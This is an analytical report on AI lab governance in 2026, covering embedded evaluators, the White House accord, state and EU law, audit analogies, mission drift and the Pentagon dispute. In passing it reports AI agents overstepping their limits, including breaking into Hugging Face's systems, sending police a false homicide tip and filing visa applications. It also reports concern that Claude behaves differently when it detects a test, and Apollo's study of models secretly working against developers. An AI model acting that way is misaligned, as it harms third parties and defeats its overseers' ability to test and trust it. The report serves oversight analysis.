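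Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic and METR probably had to bargain over these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites an earlier Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

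METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Donors and public bodies fund it, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months. But Anthropic chose METR, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient with the company it evaluates.

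There is some evidence that METR's reviews change what Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated version of the review that covered changes METR expected Anthropic to make. For the review, METR saw five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It is much harder to find a case where an outside review changed whether Anthropic released a model.

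Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, has the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish. Companies have a security reason to limit access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

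### The partnership with Accenture

Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each plan to put at least $1 billion over five years into expanding capacity for independent assessments. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended.

Anthropic's share comes to at least $200 million a year, more than METR raised in its best-publicised half-year, so the partnership could pay for far more testers than a charity can. But it may struggle to meet Anthropic's own criteria for independence, which require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, with annual revenue of around $70 billion, would survive losing Anthropic, but the loss might be harder on the unit that does the testing. Accenture also sells services built on Claude, Anthropic's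 model. If Faculty, its subsidiary, found a serious flaw in Claude, Accenture could lose business by publishing it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months. It will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
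- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It may also test the company's monitoring, if the two can agree on the scope.
- **Transluce** will spend about six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The table compares two of these arrangements with the examiners that American bank regulators station inside the largest banks, a comparison Anthropic has made itself.

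| Question | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | The supervisor chooses them; banks pay compulsory fees | Anthropic chose METR; donors and public bodies pay | OpenAI chose Apollo |
| Access | Any record they need | Most internal tools, but no customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and approved staff |
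| Standard | Banking law and published rules | METR's own judgement | Four claims agreed with OpenAI |
| Publication | Very little, since most findings are confidential | Its findings, with limited redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential evidence |
| Disagreement | The supervisor can order the bank to change | METR can say so publicly | Apollo can say so publicly |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can limit a report without vetoing it. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but perhaps not what it was. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

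Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that the pilots are short, that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves individual team members. Goodfire looks more like a contractor than a checker, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion.

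OpenAI replied, in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not approved. The programme is a real improvement on what came before. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days on site, or 18 working days in total, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered less reliable than people. By comparison, Apollo's six people could put in up to 24 months of work between them.

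Hours of outside testing count for less if the testers have poor access to the model. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests multiplying each hour by one factor for the tester's independence and another for access. The access factors, which Mehta calls illustrative, run from 1.0 for a model's full internals to 0.2 for the interface that customers use, so a thousand hours of testing through the customer interface would count as 200 at most. The total measures testing effort, so a high figure would not show that a model was safe. But labs could publish the total for every release, which would make it easier to spot an "independent evaluation" that consisted of a week with the public product.

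### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed an accord with President Trump in which they committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, citing the accord's text, reports that the auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

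The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Three weeks later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the signatories were working on different versions of self-regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detail. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of its commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some signatories had to do little to meet the promise of a board committee, because OpenAI's committee dates from 2024 and Alphabet's general risk committee was almost a year old when Google signed.

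Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. That month Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia's police and interacted improperly with government websites. In one case, an agent had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form. The Force then declared that reporting security incidents and repairing any harm were "not optional" for companies.

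The legal basis for that statement is unclear. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the reported demand included no way to monitor compliance and no penalty. Three days before the statement appeared in the press, Clayton had described mandatory reporting as something the Force was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Mehta found that neither of the two federal agencies best placed to collect such reports had a mandate to require them. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the Force has since set up committees on reporting and on accountability. Its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. Its charter, quoted in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, calls for improvements under existing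 authorities, which suggests that the Force will not propose a new law.

Existing law could still make the accord partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the Force's leaders. A signatory would take a legal risk if it advertised an independent audit it had never had, but a much smaller one if it did little and said little about it.

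The government's own testing is voluntary as well. According to PPC Land, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a pre-release review of the most capable models, which developers may choose to join. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it.

### What state and European law require

| Law | Main duties | Who is covered | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
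| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In full, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Large developers, defined much as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
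| EU AI Act | Test models, including by attacking them; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Developers of general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

SB 53 requires companies to disclose a good deal but not to hire an auditor. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors, and one that makes little use of them can comply by saying so. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028.

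California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the attack may not have qualified. The Super Intelligence Force's demand would cover many more incidents, but California's rule carries a penalty.

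Auditors also need oversight, and two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed different ways to provide it. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers with a certificate get some protection from lawsuits over injuries. That protection would give labs a strong reason to seek certification, but certifiers competing for clients might relax their standards. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. A register would cost little and help a board choose an auditor, but it would not show whether a particular audit was done well.

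The European Union has the strongest powers over a developer that disagrees with it. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also impose large fines. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's recent annual revenue of about $68 billion would be roughly $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

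The European rules are weaker on access and on models that never reach the market. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code of practice accompanying the Act calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. They also find that evaluators often get limited access and little time. Mehta notes that the Act largely does not cover tools a lab builds only for its own use. A lab usually runs its most capable models internally before it sells them, so the Commission may have little authority over them when they are newest.

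Public authorities can also go to court under more general laws. In its November lawsuit against OpenAI, California claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Unlike Apollo and METR, which can only publish their findings, a court can order OpenAI to change its conduct, although the process is slow.

### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also give an outside body power over its decisions by contract. Meta began doing this in 2019 by creating the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Board and later added $150 million. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back when it dislikes a ruling.

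In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions, which bind Meta to restore or remove particular posts. The Board has also made over 300 recommendations about Meta's policies, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part.

Meta keeps control over everything else. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised Meta for acting hastily but could not reverse the changes. Meta also keeps some financial influence, because it decides whether to add money when the trust runs low.

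Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies create bodies with irrevocable funding and publish reasoned decisions. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for cause. By contrast, Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms under an agreement that is not public. As members of the Board, Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in its reputation, though they concede it is far from perfect.

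Binding decisions would hurt an AI company's business much more than they hurt Meta's. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring a post, while a lab could lose its lead by holding back a model for three months. Speed is another problem, since the Board normally allows itself up to 90 days for a case and a lab may replace a model within a few months. A similar body would be more useful for narrower questions it could settle quickly, such as whether a company had followed its own framework before a release or whether a redaction in an evaluator's report was justified. OpenAI could let such a body make the final decision on Apollo's redactions at very little commercial cost.

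### What a listed company must disclose

Since its listing, Anthropic has had to file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC. These must cover its finances, the main risks to its business and the board's role in overseeing those risks. The company must also announce certain major events, usually within four business days. Investors can sue over false statements, and the SEC can impose penalties.

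The SEC's rule on disclosing material cybersecurity incidents concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so it mostly does not cover an AI agent that breaks into somebody else's network. If Claude attacked a hospital, Anthropic would have to disclose the attack only if another rule required it, for instance because leaving it out would make an earlier statement misleading.

"Material" also means important to a reasonable investor. Under SB 53, an incident that destroys more than $1 billion of property is a catastrophe, but $1 billion is less than 0.07% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at listing. Such an incident would probably still be material, because lawsuits and new regulation might follow. A near miss that nobody outside had noticed might not be material, although it could be the best warning of a disaster.

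### Extending Sarbanes-Oxley to safety

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to personally certify its financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false report can lead to up to 20 years in prison. Managers must assess each year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must check this too. A newly listed company does not have to comply with the rules on controls until its second annual report, which for Anthropic probably means early 2028.

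In The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues for similar rules on critical AI safety controls. She reasons that the intrusions by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests came from organisational failures of a kind that auditors are good at finding. Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other, and nobody had configured the test environments properly.

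A safety version could require the chief executive and a named safety officer to certify every quarter that the company had followed its framework and had told the board and the auditor about every serious weakness in its controls. The auditor would then test the controls. OpenAI, for example, expects an alarm about an agent to reach its staff within 30 minutes. An auditor could test this by planting several hundred harmless violations, without telling the staff who handle alarms, and counting how many led to an alert in time.

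An auditor's tests can detect failures that happen fairly often. If an auditor runs *n* independent tests and finds no failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Three hundred clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of 1%. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million clean tests, and each would have to resemble the real danger. An auditor could honestly certify that a control usually works, but not that a catastrophe will never happen.

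A financial auditor has advantages that a safety auditor lacks. Accounting rules define revenue and debt, while labs still write their own definitions of acceptable risk. A bank can confirm how much cash a company holds, but most evidence about an unreleased model comes from the lab that built it. The model may also behave differently when tested. According to Zhang, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Claude might do this when it detects or infers a test. A safety auditor therefore needs enough access to training records and internal logs to see how the model behaves at other times.

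Even in accounting, it took regulation to make auditors more independent. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen a strong reason not to offend Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring them, and created a public board to inspect their work. Anthropic could apply the first two rules to Accenture without waiting for a law. Accenture could stop selling Claude-based services through the unit that tests Claude, and Anthropic's safety and risk committee could choose the assessors, approve their fees and receive their reports directly.

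Financial auditors have leverage because a listed company needs audited accounts to meet its legal duties and may struggle to raise money without them. A lab, by contrast, can release a model whatever its safety assessor thinks. Lawmakers could change this by requiring the assessor's opinion before a release and giving a regulator a short period to object. A milder rule would let the lab go ahead against the assessor's advice if the chief executive published the advice and signed a statement explaining why it was rejected.

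## Testing whether the mission survives commercial pressure

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales predict that listed companies tend to lose their social purpose over time, even when many shareholders want to keep it. They call this process amoral drift. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, and OpenAI may list in 2027.

### How amoral drift works

Hart and Zingales explain the drift mainly through takeover bids. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the steps:

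1. A company gives up some profit for a social reason.
2. A bidder who plans to drop the social policy offers shareholders more than the current price.
3. Each shareholder weighs the extra money against the harm, but counts the harm only to the extent that they feel responsible for it.
4. Where there are many small shareholders, nobody feels responsible, so even those who dislike the plan sell.
5. Directors who want to keep control see this coming and drop the policy themselves, before anyone bids.

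The result depends mostly on the third step. Suppose a shareholder with 1,000 shares is offered $10 a share above the market price, or $10,000 in all. They would give up $100,000 to prevent the harm if the choice were theirs alone, but their shares have only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the bid. The harm therefore counts for 10 cents in their decision, and they sell. If every shareholder reasons this way, the bid succeeds even though each of them would have paid to stop it.

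Hart and Zingales add that directors often believe they have a legal duty to maximise the value of the shares, in which case the company moves away from its social mission even without a takeover bid. Founders can resist this by writing the social policy into the charter, issuing supervoting shares or creating a board that shareholders cannot replace. Anthropic has a version of all three. A hostile bidder cannot buy it without the consent of both the founders and the trust's directors, which largely rules out a takeover as a threat to the mission.

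The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that AI companies also drift from their missions through the influence of employees and cloud providers, which it calls superstakeholders. A young lab cannot afford to pay them fully in cash, so it pays them partly in shares. Salaried staff and ordinary suppliers usually prefer a stable company, because they lose if it fails and gain little if it does extremely well. Owning shares gives superstakeholders a reason to favour risk. In February 2024, for example, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter acknowledges that its account of how these incentives affected the 2023 crisis is speculative.

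The chapter suggests two remedies. A lab could give staff more shares after three years if it met its safety goals and avoided accidents. It could also borrow at low interest from investors who share its mission, with the debt turning into shares and reducing existing owners' stakes if the lab abandons that mission. Both remedies need someone independent to judge the lab's conduct, and three years is too short for dangers that emerge slowly. The chapter also says that a private start-up might not find enough investors willing to accept low interest. Anthropic's listing eases that problem because the company can now raise money from the general public.

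### Why start-up finance clashes with a mission

Venture capital deals normally leave control of a start-up with its founders, its investors or both, and let them earn very large returns if it succeeds. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that sharing control in this way helps people with different skills and appetites for risk to trust each other. OpenAI and Anthropic departed from the usual terms in three ways, and Weiss finds a weakness in each:

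- **Outside guardians.** They may hold the votes, but the company still needs investors' money, cloud providers' computing and the founders' knowledge. Even guardians who care only about the public may give way if the alternative is watching the company fail. They also know less about the technology than the founders do, so they may miss dangers.
- **Capped profits.** A cap does little to restrain a technology company that invests to get early access to models or to sell computing. It can also make owners less willing to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, including a loss caused by stricter safety rules.
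- **A special legal form.** Directors already have wide discretion without it, and investors in start-ups rarely sue, because a reputation for suing founders would harm them in later deals.

Weiss thinks that such structures are worth adopting only if they change decisions without driving away the money and staff a company needs, and that the best-known examples struggle to do both. The warning about money applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. SoftBank made part of its investment in OpenAI conditional on a restructuring, whereas Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November with its trust in place. Investors may object more to a limit on their returns than to outsiders on the board. The power of Anthropic's founders and employees to overrule the trust may also have reassured investors.

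### What a three-month pause would cost Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic stopped training new models for three months. Assume its cloud contracts total $450 billion, payments are spread evenly over seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel or resell any capacity.

- Over ten years, it would pay $450 billion ÷ 40 quarters, or about $11 billion in three months.
- Over seven years, it would pay $450 billion ÷ 28 quarters, or about $16 billion.

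According to Zvi, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, which would cover the payments for two to three years even if customers paid nothing. The listing has since added to its reserves.

Payments will not be even in practice. The $70.7 billion of commitments due within a year of 30 September is about $18 billion a quarter, slightly above the range. Zvi's total of roughly $800 billion would raise the range to $20–29 billion a quarter, although totals of that size appear to include capacity Anthropic may decline. Even at $29 billion a quarter, the June reserves would last more than a year.

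Anthropic would owe this money whether or not it paused, so the extra cost of pausing would come from other sources. It could also still use some of the computing during a pause by moving chips from training to serving customers, because demand exceeds its capacity.

The sum leaves out three costs, and only lost sales are easy to estimate. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, and Zvi thinks it would have grown faster if Anthropic's models had compared better with its rivals'. If a pause cut the next quarter's growth from 45% to zero, revenue would be $16.8 billion instead of $24.4 billion, a loss of $7.6 billion. If Anthropic also withdrew its existing models, it would lose the whole $24.4 billion.

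Second, researchers who want to train models might leave Anthropic for a lab that was still training them, and a lower share price would make it cheaper for them to go. Third, Anthropic could fall behind its rivals. According to Zvi, the company says in its prospectus that it will lose to them unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. If that is right, a three-month delay could grow into a much longer one.

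So Anthropic can afford a three-month pause. The main commercial argument against a pause is the fear of falling behind, which cash reserves don't remove.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it asked the company to remove every restriction on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

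On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

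Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin first paused the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as saying that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. On 27 August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's entire written case was a four-page memorandum, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban even though it called the company a risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that Lin made her order permanent.

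The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, applying a broader law under which a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as looking at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They held that Anthropic had manipulated the product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that they also rejected the retaliation claim because they thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract dispute, not Anthropic's opinions.

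The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request.

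The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's $35 billion revenue in the year to 30 September 2026. The ban on contractors threatened far more, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic's computing, all work for the Pentagon. Investors were not put off, and the appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion after its exclusion. Amodei could not have foreseen this in February, when he knew that rivals could take the work because Hegseth had told him that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. But Amodei, the chief executive, conducted the negotiations himself, so the refusal is better evidence of his commitment than of the trust's influence.

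The appeals ruling also makes the next refusal riskier. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Hart and Zingales worried about pressure from shareholders, but in this case the pressure to drop a commitment came from a customer with the power to punish the company.

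### A record of conduct

The table sets decisions that cost a company money or time beside decisions that loosened its commitments.

| Company | Gave up money or time | Relaxed or dropped a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused to allow two military uses of Claude, February 2026 | Agreed to drop most of its other restrictions on the Pentagon |
| Anthropic | Limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, April 2026 | Removed its pledge to pause alone, February 2026 |
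| Anthropic | Paused some training environments for several weeks, summer 2026 | |
| OpenAI | Paused some training, July to September 2026 | Replaced capped returns with ordinary shares, October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Planned to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business, until two attorneys general intervened |
| Google | Did not renew its Project Maven contract, 2018 | Ended talks on independence for DeepMind, 2021; made its danger thresholds less precise, 2025 |
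| xAI | No comparable case made public | Dropped its public benefit status, 2024; changed many commitments from "would" to "may", 2025 |

Most entries in the first column have another plausible explanation. The pauses followed intrusions by the companies' own models, which could have brought lawsuits and regulation. A model that exceeds its authorised scope is also a poor product. Google acted after its staff protested. The Pentagon dispute is the clearest test because a customer wanted to pay, no accident had forced a decision, and the customer could turn to rivals.

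The first column lists single choices by managers, while most entries in the second are changes to rules or structures. These companies have sometimes acted cautiously while reducing their obligation to do so in the future. Counting the entries would prove little, because companies tend to announce their sacrifices and outsiders seldom learn that a lab released a model a month too early.

### What three companies can prove

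AI Now Institute published Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed. Lévesque compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. If structure mattered most, the three companies should behave differently under financial pressure. Lévesque finds that they converge on commercial goals because they all need enormous amounts of capital.

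Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026), an announcement of the study, states the conclusion in two ways. The more modest version is that structure alone does not force a company to keep its mission. Three companies are enough to support this, because even one that kept its protective structure and still abandoned its mission would show that structure does not guarantee good conduct.

A comparison of three companies cannot establish the other version of the claim, that these structures cannot withstand financial pressure. The companies differ in age, size, founders and sources of money as well as in legal form, so nobody can isolate the effect of legal form. All three are also still at the frontier, and a lab whose structure made it turn down money might have fallen behind and been left out of the comparison. The Pentagon dispute is also hard to reconcile with Lévesque's broader claim that the companies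 resolve any tension in favour of financial interest, unless Anthropic expected to benefit financially from its refusal.

Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken companies' missions further, but also to give outsiders new ways to hold companies to their commitments, through shareholder activism and securities law.

### The race argument and calls to slow down together

The leaders of the largest labs say that none of them can slow down alone, because the others would overtake it.

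Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or slow down, and each ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Racing while the other slows scores 4, slowing together scores 3, racing together scores 2, and slowing alone scores 1. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 2, although both would score 3 if they slowed together.

Employees of frontier AI companies proposed a response to competitive pressure in the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in late July 2026 with support from two nonprofits. It drew more than 1,300 signatures. According to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, the letter warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development before competition made that impossible. Truthout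 objects that such a plan could let the same few companies define the dangers and write the rules, without addressing who should own the technology.

Amodei made a similar case in his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he thought democracies could slow down only to a limited extent, because they feel they must stay ahead of China, and that he considered the more ambitious global agreements unlikely. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Zvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will host outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

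Critics see this as an excuse for inaction. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a lab cannot slow its competitors but point out that it can slow itself. Each lab can also publish who has the power to stop its models, without waiting for others or slowing down. The pauses of 2026 partly support this argument. OpenAI halted some of its training while competitors carried on, and two months later it was raising money at a valuation that could exceed $1.4 trillion. However, those pauses were short and followed serious incidents, so they are weak evidence on whether a lab could slow down alone for a year.

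The leaders' own statements also suggest a more hopeful game, in which each lab prefers slowing together (a score of 4) to winning the race by continuing while the other slows (a score of 3). A lab in this game would race only because it expected its rival to race, so reliable evidence that the rival had slowed down would be enough to change its decision. Embedded evaluators could supply that evidence if the labs allowed them to report on the pace of training.

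An agreement between AI companies to slow down may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to delay their products could be seen as one. A good motive might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defense that competition itself was too dangerous.

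This objection applies much less to a slowdown required by law than to a private agreement. Companies are generally allowed to lobby together for legislation that would bind all of them, and Congress could exempt a safety agreement from competition law. The employees' letter appealed to the government, so it carried less legal risk than a deal among chief executives would.

### Pledges to share the wealth

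Three companies or their leaders have also proposed giving away part of the wealth from AI. VandeHei and Allen describe the plans:

| Proposal | Who would benefit | Approximate value | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund | Causes the fund supports | $75 billion at the listing valuation | Who decides what benefits the public |
| Musk gives every American child one SpaceX share | Children | $10.5 billion, or about $145 each | How he would distribute the shares |
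| Altman suggests giving the US government 5% of OpenAI | Americans, through a national investment fund | $70 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation | Probably needs approval from Congress |

Including earlier pledges by founders and employees, roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares are now intended for public causes. These large sums respond to a real complaint that a few owners will keep the gains from a technology that affects everyone.

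Gifts of shares do not make a dangerous model less likely. Anthropic's fund will hold shares without ordinary votes, and Musk would still control SpaceX after giving every child a share. The gifts are worth most if the companies grow quickly, and they would be worth little after a catastrophe that ruined the company. They would not compensate anyone for harm caused by a model.

A government stake could even make oversight worse. If the federal government owned 5% of OpenAI at that valuation, a safety order that cut the share price by 10% would cost it $7 billion. Tech Policy Press argues that small public stakes without control could give AI companies political cover. Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable". A government can take a share of the profits through taxes instead, which would not tie its income to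 one company's share price.
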